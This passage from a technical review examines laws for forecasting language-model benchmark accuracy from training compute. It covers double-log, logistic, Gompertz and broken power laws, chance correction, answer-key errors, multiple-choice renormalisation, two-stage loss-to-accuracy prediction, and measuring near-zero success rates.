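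Single tasks were far less predictable. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short description, the predicted error rate differed from the measured one by 26%, 80% and 82% on the three collections. The law works for an average over tasks, and Gadre and colleagues leave predicting individual tasks to future work.

### Symmetric and lopsided S-curves

The logit is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. The third law makes it linear in log compute:

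log(Q/(1 − Q)) = a + b log C

Solving for Q gives a logistic curve,

Q = 1/(1 + (C_mid/C)^b)

where C_mid is the compute at which the model scores 50%. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds by 10^b. If b is 0.5, the odds roughly triple, and a score of 10% becomes 26% and then 53%. The curve runs from 0 to 1 and, like the double logarithm, has no value for scores of exactly 0% or 100%.

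The threshold example in the previous section gives one reason to expect such a curve, because a bell-shaped spread of question difficulty produces a symmetric S. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) argues more simply that accuracy should rise about linearly with ability, except on benchmarks that are far too easy or far too hard, and that an S-curve joins these cases smoothly.

Owen (2024) fitted logistic curves of this kind to relate compute to scores on BIG-Bench and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Owen pooled public models from different families, which is risky because some developers get much more ability out of the same compute than others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, dealt with this by measuring ability directly.

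They collected the scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 families on eight public benchmarks. Then they used principal component analysis, a method for finding the few weighted sums of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first sum, close to an overall average, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together for about 97%. Within each family, the first sum rose almost linearly with log compute. The logit of a score on a new task then becomes a linear function of the three sums, S₁, S₂ and S₃:

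log(Q/(1 − Q)) = a + b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃

Model families differ only in how quickly compute raises the sums. If a family's sums are all linear in log compute, the equation reduces to the simple logit law for that family.

Ruan and colleagues normally fitted the equation to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2 7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOPs) and tested it on 30 trained with more. They tried it on four tasks from Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For two arithmetic tasks, they cut the compute limit to a quarter because the usual limit would have included many models with nearly perfect scores in the fit. The forecasts were accurate even when most of the fitted models did poorly, and much better than forecasts from compute alone. They published their fitted curves in May 2024 and later checked them against 20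 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, again with good results.

However, these forecasts address an easier problem than the ones about compute. An analyst needs a large model's scores on the eight public benchmarks to place it on the curve, so the model must already exist. The analyst could instead extrapolate the sums from smaller models of the same family, but a weighted sum of benchmark scores can't keep rising in a straight line, because each score stops at 100%.

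The five-token example still bends after a logit transformation. The logits of its five scores are −4.99, −2.41, −0.91, 0.14 and 1.00, so the steps between them shrink from 2.58 to 1.50, 1.05 and 0.86. Like every curve that the double logarithm straightens, the example is a Gompertz curve when its untransformed scores are plotted against log compute. A Gompertz curve is an S-curve with unequal halves, which leaves the bottom abruptly, is steepest at 37% (1/e) and approaches the top slowly. A logistic curve is symmetric about its midpoint and steepest there, at 50%.

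Logistic and Gompertz curves differ most at low scores. As models get smaller, a very low score on a logistic curve falls as a power of compute, whereas on a Gompertz curve −log Q grows as a power of compute, so the score falls much faster. A logistic curve drawn through the third and fourth rows of the table would put the first model at 4.7% instead of 0.7%.

Good data for the middle of a curve may not be enough to identify its shape. *EdgeBench* (2026), a ByteDance study, measured how the scores of AI agents rise with the hours they spend on a task, so its horizontal axis is working time, not training compute. The researchers averaged scores over many tasks and fitted several curves, each with its own ceiling. On a scale of 0 to 100, the typical error was 0.390 points for the logistic curve, 0.402 for the Gompertz curve and 0.404 for a Weibull curve. These three fitted almost equally well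 even though they are steepest at different scores. In log time, the Weibull curve is lopsided in the opposite direction from the Gompertz curve, with its steepest point at 63% of the ceiling. A straight line in log time fitted clearly worse, with an error of 0.717.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) analyses scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with both an ordinary logit and an asymmetric one that has a flatter upper tail.

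### Power laws with bends in them

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, join several power laws, each a straight segment on log-log axes, with smooth bends. With one bend, or "break", the law for an error rate is

Err = a + b C^(−c₀) × (1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

The constant a is the error that remains at unlimited compute. When C is much smaller than d, the large bracket is close to 1, and Err − a has slope −c₀ on log-log axes. When C is much larger than d, the bracket is close to (C/d)^(−c₁), which makes the slope −(c₀ + c₁). So d locates the break and c₁ is the change of slope. A small f makes the break sharp, while a large f spreads it over many orders of magnitude. If small models perform at chance, c₀ is zero and the curve starts flat. If the slope changes sign, error can rise before it falls, which none of the other three laws allows. The logarithm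 of Err − a is undefined wherever the measured error is at or below a.

The law needs six constants for one break and three more for each additional break. Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that enough segments can fit any smooth curve, so they judged the law by extrapolation. They compared it with four older formulas on 20 language curves, which show how error or loss changes with the amount of training data, and it extrapolated best on 15. Ten of the curves came from BIG-Bench tasks, all with one small model design of 262 million parameters, and the law extrapolated best on seven of them. On one of the other three, a unit-conversion task with a single worked example, its error was about seven times that of the best older formula.

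A broken neural scaling law cannot predict a break from data that lie well before it. When Caballero and colleagues trained small networks to add four-digit numbers, the curve steepened at about 415 training examples. They could extrapolate it accurately only if the fit included runs with at least 720 examples, and by then the jump had begun. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a successor with several inputs, such as model size, data and training steps, which also needs data points sufficiently close to a break to predict what happens beyond it.

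Krajewski and colleagues fitted a one-break law to accuracy on their twelve benchmarks, and it predicted their larger models slightly less well on average than the double logarithm did, despite having six constants instead of two. When they fitted it to all their models, all twelve breaks fell at more compute than their largest model had used, and the ceiling for GSM8K was an impossible 152%. The fitted law was evidently approximating a gentle curve with a very wide break, and in such a case neither d nor a describes anything real.

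### Guesses at the bottom and wrong labels at the top

The double logarithm and the simple logit both assume that scores start at 0 and end at 1, which is often false. Chance correction moves the score from pure guessing, such as 25% with four options, to zero:

Q' = (Q − Q_random)/(1 − Q_random)

The formula assumes that a model can solve a share Q' of the questions and picks answers at random for the rest. Its score is then Q' + (1 − Q') × Q_random, and solving for Q' gives the correction. On a four-option test, a score of 40% becomes 0.20 and 100% stays at 1. A score of 24% becomes slightly negative, so its logarithm and logit are undefined.

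The result depends heavily on Q_random when scores are low. Krajewski and colleagues estimated it for most multiple-choice tests by training ten tiny models and averaging their scores. This gave 29.1% for ARC-Easy and 21.5% for the harder ARC-Challenge, rather than the 25% one might assume for both. If a model scores 30% on ARC-Easy, a chance level of 25% gives a corrected score Q' of 0.067 and a −log Q' of 2.7, while the measured 29.1% gives 0.013 and 4.4. A four-point error in the chance level would therefore move the left end of the line a long way.

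Even a perfect model can score below 100%, because answer keys contain mistakes. If 10% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 90%. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, found pervasive label errors and revised questions from fifteen popular benchmarks to remove errors and ambiguity. Leading models still failed some elementary word problems in the revised versions, so label errors do not explain every lost point.

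BIRD and Spider test whether a model can turn a question into a database query. *SALUS* (2026) estimates that about 37% of the tasks in the November 2025 release of BIRD and 27% of those in Spider have annotation errors. The errors in BIRD remained even after a review by the BIRD team.

A ceiling bends the double-log plot at high compute, since −log Q stops falling. The remedy is the same as for pretraining loss, which is to add a floor:

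−log Q = A/C^α + E

Here E is the floor for −log Q, not for pretraining loss, so the highest possible score is exp(−E). If the ceiling is 90%, E is 0.105. A model that scores 85% has a −log Q of 0.163, so nearly two thirds of its apparent shortfall comes from the answer key. Before taking the logit, the analyst can divide the score by the ceiling.

The ceiling is hard to determine. When Krajewski and colleagues estimated it from the data, they got a ceiling of 1 for seven of their twelve benchmarks and plausible lower values for three others, such as 0.95 for LAMBADA. They consider the estimates for the remaining two, 0.78 and 0.51, unlikely to be correct because none of the models in those fits had come near a perfect score.

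Studies of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers, face the same problem. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits a logistic curve to the pass rate, estimating the ceiling from the data, and interprets that ceiling as the performance a method would reach with very large compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns against reading fitted ceilings as long-run limits. In its experiments, a logistic curve and a line with no ceiling agreed well over the range of compute used for fitting and diverged only at higher compute. A ceiling estimated by checking the answer key is better supported than one estimated by fitting a curve.

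| Law | Axes that make it straight | What the slope measures | End points | Undefined when | Constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double logarithm: −log Q = A/C^α | log(−log Q) against log C | How fast −log Q shrinks; near the top, how fast errors shrink | 0 and 1 | Q is 0 or 1 | 2 |
| Exponential in loss: Err = ε − k exp(−γL) | log(ε − Err) against L | Proportional gain over the worst error for each nat of loss removed | Error from ε down to ε − k exp(−γE) | Err is ε or more | 3, plus those of the loss law |
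| Logit: log(Q/(1 − Q)) = a + b log C | Logit of Q against log C | Growth of the odds of a right answer | 0 and 1 | Q is 0 or 1 | 2 |
| Broken power law, one break | log(Err − a) against log C, in two segments | Power-law exponent of each segment | Error falls to a; may start flat at chance | Err is a or less | 6 |

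## From the probability of the right answer to multiple-choice accuracy

All four laws describe a finished score. On a multiple-choice test, that score is computed from the model's probabilities in several steps, and one of them removes much of the regularity that makes the probabilities predictable. The log-probability of the correct answer determines a model's chance of an exact match when it has to write the answer out. But when the model picks from a list, its grade also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, which that log-probability doesn't measure. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) measured how much each step weakens the link between score and compute. Its results qualify the 2023 mirage paper's advice to forecast with continuous metrics. Schaeffer led both papers.

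### One question, four scores

Suppose a test asks which gas plants take in for photosynthesis and offers carbon dioxide, oxygen, nitrogen and hydrogen. Usually, the evaluator doesn't have the model write an answer, but appends each option to the question in turn and records the probability that the model gives to those words. The four probabilities are small and don't add up to 1, because the text could continue in many other ways. Here are the probabilities for three imaginary models.

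| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide (correct) | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| Oxygen | 0.012 | 0.027 | 0.070 |
| Nitrogen | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| Hydrogen | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Answer log-probability | −3.91 | −3.91 | −3.22 |
| Renormalised probability of the correct option | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

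The answer log-probability is the logarithm of the first row. Its exponential is a probability over the whole vocabulary, in competition with every text the model could write. To compare only the listed options, the evaluator divides it by the sum of all four:

q = p(correct) / (p(correct) + p(wrong))

Here p(wrong) is the total probability of the three wrong options. For models A and B, this renormalised probability, q, is 0.020/0.050, or 0.40. Accuracy depends only on which of the four shares is largest. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between each share and its ideal value, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest.

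Models A and B have the same answer log-probability and the same q, 0.40, but A is right and B is wrong. Model A splits the other 0.60 into 0.24, 0.20 and 0.16, so carbon dioxide has the largest share. Model B puts 0.54 on oxygen, which is more than it puts on carbon dioxide. With four options, a model is always right if q is above 0.5 and always wrong if q is below 0.25, because at least one wrong option must then have a larger share. Between those values, the grade also depends on how the model splits the remaining probability among the wrong options.

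Model C would mislead a forecaster who tracked only the answer log-probability. It gives carbon dioxide twice the probability that model A does, which looks like progress. But the probability of oxygen has increased even more, and model C does worse than model A on all three of the later measures.

Converting the log-probability of the right answer to a probability only transforms the measure, so the models stay in the same order. Renormalising over the answer options changes the metric, because it also requires the probabilities of the wrong options.

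### Correlation with compute, question by question

Schaeffer and colleagues tested these steps on five families of open models: Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360. The models are small and old by the standards of 2026, and none has more than 13 billion parameters. Pythia has sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, while the LLM360 data come from a single 7-billion-parameter model, Amber, saved at 13 points during its training. The team found that INCITE behaved slightly differently from the rest, and suspects that its training data included benchmark questions.

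They scored all the models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they then calculated the rank correlation between score and compute across the models in a family. A rank correlation is 1 if every increase in compute brings a higher score, and about 0 if scores show no trend as compute increases. Each metric therefore has a distribution of correlations, with one value per question.

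On ARC Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 in every model family examined when the score was the answer log-probability. Converting log-probabilities to probabilities left the rank correlations unchanged because it preserves the order of the scores. After renormalisation, only about 40% of questions had a correlation above 0.75. Switching from the renormalised probability to the Brier score made little difference, but switching to accuracy lowered the correlations further.

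The other benchmarks gave similar results. Answer log-probability correlated most strongly with compute, followed by probability, renormalised probability, Brier score and accuracy. Schaeffer and colleagues checked this order for every combination of benchmark and model family, with each of four ways of summarising the distribution. It held in at least 82.4% of cases for Pearson correlations, which measure how close the points lie to a straight line, and in at least 85.6% and 90.4% for two rank correlations, Spearman's and Kendall's respectively.

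Part of the drop at accuracy comes from the method of measurement, because tied grades lower the Spearman correlation with compute. If only the largest model in a family of eight gets a question right, the correlation is only 0.58 because the other seven tie at zero, even though nothing about the pattern is irregular. Ties cannot explain the fall from 90% to 40%, since the scores before and after renormalisation are both continuous.

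Schaeffer and colleagues also did not hold out the larger models and try to predict their performance. They computed correlations across each whole model family, so their results show where the relationship with compute weakens but not how large the resulting extrapolation error would be.

### Wrong options gain probability too

The logit of q shows why renormalisation does so much damage:

log(q/(1 − q)) = log p(correct) − log p(wrong)

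Both terms on the right-hand side tend to rise with compute. A better model has presumably learned that the name of a gas should follow a question about gases, which makes all four options more likely. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities on the correct and wrong options tend to increase together, but among questions with the same probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

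The difference between two rising trends is hard to forecast even when each trend is fairly regular. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.0 to log p(correct) and 0.9 to log p(wrong), the log odds rise by 0.1. An analyst who overestimates the first slope by only 5% would forecast a rise of 0.15, which is 50% too high. Even a perfect forecast of p(wrong) would not determine whether the model's answer is graded correct, because that depends on the single most probable wrong option, which can differ in a larger model.

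The Brier score does not solve this problem, because it is computed from the renormalised shares. When q is 0.40, the score is 0.48 if the three wrong options share the rest equally and 0.72 if one of them takes it all. Accuracy falls from 1 to 0 between the same two cases, so the Brier score, which varies less, is easier to predict from q. But renormalising discards the right answer's probability over the whole vocabulary, which follows compute closely, and that probability can't be recovered from the shares.

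This is compatible with the mirage paper, in which the Brier score removed the jumps from LaMDA's multiple-choice results. A score averaged over a benchmark can rise smoothly even if it goes up and down on individual questions. The Brier score often gives a smooth average, but that doesn't guarantee a dependable relationship with compute.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend to the probability of every wrong option of every question, but leave open whether anyone could extrapolate these trends accurately. They also argue that fluctuations in these probabilities do not average out over a benchmark, because moving probability from one wrong option to another affects accuracy only if one of the two was close to beating the correct option.

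Cancellation is not guaranteed, but a benchmark's average can be predictable without it. If wrong options compete with correct ones in much the same way at every scale, the share of questions a model gets right will be a stable function of its average answer loss, even though answer loss is a poor predictor of the result on any one question. The most common method of forecasting multiple-choice scores depends on this relationship being stable.

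### Forecasting in two steps

In two-stage prediction, an analyst first forecasts a larger model's answer loss from its compute, or from its size and training data. The analyst then uses a second curve to convert that loss into accuracy. This is usually a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off near chance when the loss is high and near 100% when the loss is low.

Meta used this method for its Llama 3 models, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes. It trained small models with compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOPs, found the best model size for each budget, and fitted a line relating compute to answer loss on ARC Challenge. To fit the sigmoid, it added the older Llama 2 models, the smallest of which used about eight times as much compute as the largest new run. The forecast slightly underestimated the accuracy of the 405-billion-parameter flagship model, which was trained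 with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs.

The flagship used 3,800 times as much compute as any model in the loss fit. Only the loss forecast had to extrapolate across that whole gap, because the Llama 2 models provided points much further along the sigmoid relating answer loss to accuracy. Those models had different training data and a different tokenizer, so using them required assuming that this relationship is the same for both families. Meta showed the result for only one benchmark.

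Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tested the method on eight benchmarks and reported the error of each step. They trained 16 "ladder" models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and used them to predict the performance of two models from the open OLMo 2 family, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. Training the whole ladder took less than 1% of the compute used for the two targets combined. By the 6ND rule, the smaller target used about 80 times as much compute as the largest ladder model, and the larger target about 200 times as much.

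To forecast the loss, Bhagia and colleagues fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, which has separate terms for parameters and tokens, to the answer loss per byte of text. Compute alone does not determine the loss, because a large model trained briefly and a small one trained for longer can use the same compute and have different losses. They fitted the sigmoid to about 1,400 checkpoints, copies of the ladder models saved during training, and added an artificial point with zero loss and perfect accuracy to stabilise the curve.

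The table shows the errors for the 7-billion-parameter model, each as a percentage of the true value. The third column gives the error from the sigmoid alone, using the model's measured loss. The last column gives the error of the actual forecast, which uses the predicted loss.

| Benchmark | Error in answer loss | Error in accuracy, from measured loss | Error in accuracy, from predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
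| PIQA | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Social IQa | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3% | 4.5% | 9.4% |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |

On the first four benchmarks, the forecasts for both targets came within about 2 percentage points of the measured accuracy. Across all eight, the average error was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. The errors were largest on ARC-Challenge, at 10.4 and 11.1 points. Meta had forecast the same benchmark well across a far larger gap in compute, so an accurate forecast for one model family is not strong evidence that forecasts on the same benchmark will be accurate for another.

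The errors from the two steps can add up or cancel out. On ARC-Challenge, the sigmoid alone was off by 7.6%, and the error in the predicted loss increased the total error. On Social IQa, the sigmoid alone was off by 4.7%, but the error in the predicted loss offset more than half of that. The forecasts for Social IQa and PIQA were therefore accurate partly by luck, which might not recur with a different target.

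The effect of an error in the forecast loss also depends on the position on the sigmoid. On the curve that Bhagia and colleagues fitted for ARC-Challenge, an error of 0.05 in the loss changes the predicted accuracy by about 6 percentage points in the middle of the curve, where accuracy is around 61%, but by only 1 point where accuracy is 96%. An accuracy forecast for a very strong model can therefore look accurate even if the loss forecast behind it was poor.

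Bhagia and colleagues looked for a way to tell in advance which benchmarks would be hard to predict. They measured how much the answer loss of a 1.3-billion-parameter model fluctuated over its last ten checkpoints. Across ten benchmarks, this fluctuation had a correlation of 0.82 with the error of the sigmoid. But most of that correlation comes from one benchmark, Winogrande, which had the noisiest loss and by far the largest error. Their figures for the other nine benchmarks give a correlation of only about 0.33.

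They later applied the same ladder to an OLMo 2 model with 32 billion parameters, which used nearly 600 times as much compute as the largest ladder model. The errors were generally larger, but the forecasts for HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa still came within 3 points.

### Other losses and another format

To account for the wrong options, Bhagia and colleagues tried forecasting a loss that includes them. They used the negative logarithm of the renormalised probability, averaged over questions. This reduced the average error in converting loss to accuracy from 3.6% to 2.75%. But the loss itself was harder to forecast, and on MMLU the complete forecasts missed by 9.0 and 10.4 points, compared with 0.6 and 0.3 for the ordinary answer loss.

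The reason is that the new loss covers a very narrow range. PIQA has two options, so a model that cannot tell them apart has a loss of 0.69, the negative logarithm of one half. At a loss of 0.65, accuracy was already 83%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, an error of 0.6% in the predicted loss became an error of 2.9% in the predicted accuracy. Including the wrong options helped on four of the smaller benchmarks, but it mostly made the loss easier to convert into accuracy and harder to forecast, as one would expect from Schaeffer and colleagues' results.

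Loss on general web text predicted accuracy surprisingly well, even though it contains no information about any of the options. Its errors on the eight benchmarks average about 2.0 and 3.5 points for the two targets, lower than those of the answer loss, mainly because it avoided the large errors on both ARC tests. Bhagia and colleagues still recommend the answer loss as a general rule. The answer loss was more accurate on MMLU and HellaSwag, which give the most reliable comparison because they have over 10,000 questions each, and loss on general text may be a poor predictor for tasks from other domains.

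All these results use the format in which the evaluator scores the text of each option. In the other common format, the prompt lists the options with letters, and the model has to choose a letter. Small models can't do this, and the ladder models gave no useful signal, so Bhagia and colleagues tracked the accuracy of the two target models during training. For each target, accuracy stayed at chance, rose sharply at about the same point on every benchmark, and then improved slowly. The sharp rise came at around 70,000 training steps for the smaller target and 20,000 for the larger. By the 6ND rule, both points correspond to roughly 1.2 to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, about six times the training compute of the largest ladder model.

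No single sigmoid fitted these curves in full. When Bhagia and colleagues fitted one to only the slow final phase, they predicted the final MMLU scores to within 0.3 and 0.4 points. But by the time they could make this fit, the smaller target had completed about half of its training and the larger one about a quarter. For the same questions and models, a forecast that used 1% of the targets' compute in one format required a large part of the target run in the other.

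### Skipping the answer loss

In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski and colleagues at Apple argue that predicting the answer loss first makes accuracy predictions worse, because converting the loss to accuracy amplifies the errors in the predicted loss. Their 130 experiments covered 48 compute budgets and five ratios of tokens to parameters, with models of up to 17 billion parameters trained on up to 350 billion tokens. They predicted accuracy directly from compute with their double-log law and compared this law with a broken power law and two versions of the two-stage method, one converting loss to accuracy with a straight line and the other with a sigmoid. They fitted every method to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and tested it on larger runs.

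| Method | Extrapolation error, relative | Extrapolation error, points | Fit error, points | R² of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-log law | 1.96% | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.986 |
| Broken power law | 2.71% | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.993 |
| Two-stage, straight line | 6.67% | 4.4 | 2.3 | 0.943 |
| Two-stage, sigmoid | 6.35% | 4.7 | 1.7 | 0.974 |

R² is the share of the variation in scores that a fit explains, so higher is better. The extrapolation errors are mean absolute errors, while the fit error is a root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large errors.

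The direct laws predicted the larger models about two to three times as accurately as the two-stage fits. On average, both direct laws also fitted the smaller models better, with a lower error and a higher R² than either two-stage version, so an analyst could have noticed the two-stage method's weakness before training a larger model. Krajewski and colleagues say the two-stage fits often match the smaller models better. The averages do not show this, but it may be true of particular benchmarks, such as ARC Challenge, where they say the two-stage sigmoid fitted better than the broken power law.

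The comparison with the two-stage method also appears to cover only five multiple-choice tests: ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag. The direct law's error in the comparison, 1.96%, is exactly the average of its errors on these five, and the broken power law's 2.71% matches its average on the same tests. Over all twelve of their benchmarks, Krajewski and colleagues report an average error of 4.72% for the direct law, more than twice as high.

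The direct law was less accurate on other benchmarks, with an average error of 9.7% on GSM8K and 13.4% on LBPP, a set of programming problems. But a direct law can be used on such tasks without first choosing which answer's loss to forecast. That choice isn't obvious for a programming problem, since many different programs would pass the tests.

Bhagia and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about direct prediction. When they combined their two steps into one formula that predicted accuracy directly from parameters and tokens, the average error rose to more than 30 points, and on CommonsenseQA the fitted curve did not change with model size.

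The two experiments differed greatly, however. Bhagia and colleagues could fit the merged formula, which has seven constants, only to the 16 finished ladder models, because mid-run checkpoints were unsuitable. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the double-log law, which has two constants, to many more training budgets, after excluding runs close to chance. Their targets used at most 6.7 times as much compute as the largest model in the fit, compared with 80 to 200 times for the OLMo 2 targets.

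A simple direct law therefore seems better when there are many closely spaced runs and the extrapolation is short. The two-stage method has an advantage when large runs are scarce, because checkpoints and even models from other families can help fit the sigmoid. Nobody has yet compared a two-constant direct law with the two-stage method over an extrapolation gap as wide as Llama 3's.

### Two-stage forecasts in 2026

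Researchers have continued to use two-stage prediction since the Apple results. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that gain layers during training. Building on Meta's method, the paper fits laws to runs of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs and uses them to choose a model that should match the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 on CORE, an average over a set of standard tasks. The chosen network starts with 5 billion parameters and grows to 7.4 billion.

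Chen and colleagues then trained the model, using about eight times as much compute as the largest run in the fit. The answer loss was within 0.002 of the forecast, and the CORE score was 0.387, compared with a forecast of 0.384 and an estimated 0.385 for GPT-3. The validation loss on general text was 0.03 below its forecast, so in this case the answer loss was easier to predict. This is a single run, and CORE is an average over tasks, which tends to be easier to predict than the score on any single task.

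The choice of intermediate measure can matter more than the choice between one-step and two-step prediction. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) extrapolates the ARC Challenge accuracy of a single model, OLMo-3-7B, to later points in its training. The typical error was 13.1 points for Gadre and colleagues' exponential formula applied to the loss on general web text, 7.1 points for a sigmoid fitted directly to accuracy and the logarithm of the number of training steps, and 2.2 points for the best of several proxy metrics.

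Krajewski and colleagues had concluded that the choice of measure hardly matters, because answer log-probability, Brier score and several kinds of text loss all tracked accuracy with an R² above 0.95. They compared the measures by how well each fitted results from models they already had, whereas the test on OLMo-3-7B compared them by their forecasts.

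## Scores at zero or at chance

All these forecasts start from small models that can already do some of the task. On hard tasks, small models often score zero, which has no logarithm or logit, even if they would occasionally succeed on a larger test. The smallest model in the five-token example has a true accuracy of 0.67%, so it scores zero on about 51% of 100-question tests.

Scores just above zero are usable but noisy. On a 100-question test, one lucky answer can raise a model's score from 1% to 2%. On a double-log plot, that covers the same distance as a rise from 50% to 55.5%, which takes five or six more right answers. On a logit plot, it covers the same distance as a rise from 50% to 67%, which takes 17 more.

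Guessing makes the problem worse. A model whose true score is 26% on a four-option test has a chance-corrected score of only 1.3%, but its raw score still varies by luck as much as any score near 26%. On 1,000 such questions, the model scores 25% or lower about a quarter of the time, and its corrected score is then zero or negative and has no logarithm. A model with a true accuracy of 1.3% on 1,000 open-ended questions would almost never score zero.

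### What happens to the slope

Suppose an analyst fits a double-log line to the first three models in the five-token example and uses it to forecast the fifth, whose true accuracy is 73.2%. The second and third scores are exact, but the first comes from a test with 100 questions.

| Result for the first model | What the analyst does | Forecast for the fifth model |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.67% | Fits all three scores | 73.2% |
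| 1 right out of 100 | Fits all three scores | 70.9% |
| 2 right out of 100 | Fits all three scores | 66.0% |
| 0 right out of 100 | Adds 1 point to every score | 71.5% |
| 0 right out of 100 | Adds 0.1 points to every score | 80.7% |
| 0 right out of 100 | Adds 0.01 points to every score | 85.8% |
| 0 right out of 100 | Drops the first model | 73.2% |

Adding a small constant allows a score of zero to be plotted on a logarithmic scale, but it distorts the fitted line. A smaller constant distorts the line more because it puts the zero further down the scale. The data don't determine which constant is right.

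Dropping the model gives the right answer here only because the other two scores are exact, and it leaves just two points, too few to test whether a line fits. Dropping a model only when it scores zero also biases the fit. The first model then stays in only when it happens to score above zero, and its average score in those cases is 1.4%, twice its true accuracy.

The value subtracted for chance also changes the fitted exponent. Suppose one model scores 30% on ARC-Easy and another, with ten times the compute, scores 45%. The fitted exponent is 0.31 if chance is set at 25%, and 0.47 if it is set at the 29.1% that Krajewski and colleagues measured for tiny models.

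Krajewski and colleagues fitted their law only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores varied more. This rule is reasonable, but it means the law describes only models that have begun to succeed. Extrapolation became reliable only above a compute threshold that differed by task, and they suggest that future studies state the threshold they used. When they trained a second set of models on general web text alone, scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. They fitted the law to the eight tasks on which accuracy rose more than 10 points above chance, so the good fits don't show whether the law holds for the others.

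Forecasting the answer loss first leaves the same problem in the second step, which converts loss into accuracy. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried this on GSM8K with the smaller Delphi models, using the loss on the worked solutions. The loss improved with compute, but the accuracies were all close to zero, so the fitted sigmoid was nearly flat and missed the largest model's score by 16 to 24 points. The Delphi team had avoided this by fitting the second step to eleven stronger models from other developers. That gave a good sigmoid, but the largest Delphi model lies near its steepest part, where errors in the forecast loss change the predicted accuracy most. A developer training the strongest model in the world would also have no stronger models to use for the fit.

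### Sampling until an answer passes

Hu and colleagues treat a test as a measurement of the probability that a model completes a task. They define the test's *resolution* as the smallest difference in that probability that it can detect. It takes more than one attempt at each of 100 questions to distinguish a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts from one that never succeeds.

Hu and colleagues' method, PassUntil, samples an answer, checks it, and repeats until r answers have passed. If this takes K samples, the estimated success rate is r/K. They set r to 1 or 2 and limited sampling to 10,000 answers for each programming problem and 100,000 for each question in other tasks.

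An estimate based on one or two successes is rough, but the double logarithm shrinks the error as long as the estimate isn't zero. At a success rate of 1 in 100,000, doubling the estimate changes the negative log only from 11.5 to 10.8. Bias is a bigger concern. If a model passes a question 1% of the time and r is 1, the average of 1/K over many repetitions is 4.7%, because an early lucky success produces a very high estimate. With r set to 2, the average of 2/K is 1.9%. When r is 1, the relative overestimate grows as the true rate falls, so it inflates the estimates for small models most and makes the line too flat.

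Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, one on code and one on a mix of code and text, each with seven sizes from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. In each series, they fitted the double-log law to the six smaller models, using parameter count in place of compute, and forecast the performance of the largest. The table gives success rates for the largest model in each series. The last column comes from fitting each question separately.

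| Task | Training data | Measured | Forecast from average scores | Forecast from separate questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Code | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval | Code and text | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding | Code and text | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie | Code and text | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The best-known result is in the first row, where the forecast missed the measured rate by only 0.05% of its value. The other three forecasts in the last column missed by 2.9%, 1.7% and 19%, so the first must be partly luck. The extrapolation was also short, since by the 6ND rule the largest model used only about 2.5 times as much compute as the next largest. It is still impressive that a line predicted success rates of a third of a percent, which an ordinary test of about 50 questions would usually record as zero.

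For their more accurate forecasts, Hu and colleagues needed the kind of smooth measure that they reject as a substitute for exact match. The small models passed some questions too rarely for the team to fit a curve to their success rates, so the team forecast the loss on the reference answers and converted it into a success rate, using the relationship between the two on easier questions. They regard the loss as a way to reduce the sampling needed, and think it would be unnecessary with enough samples.

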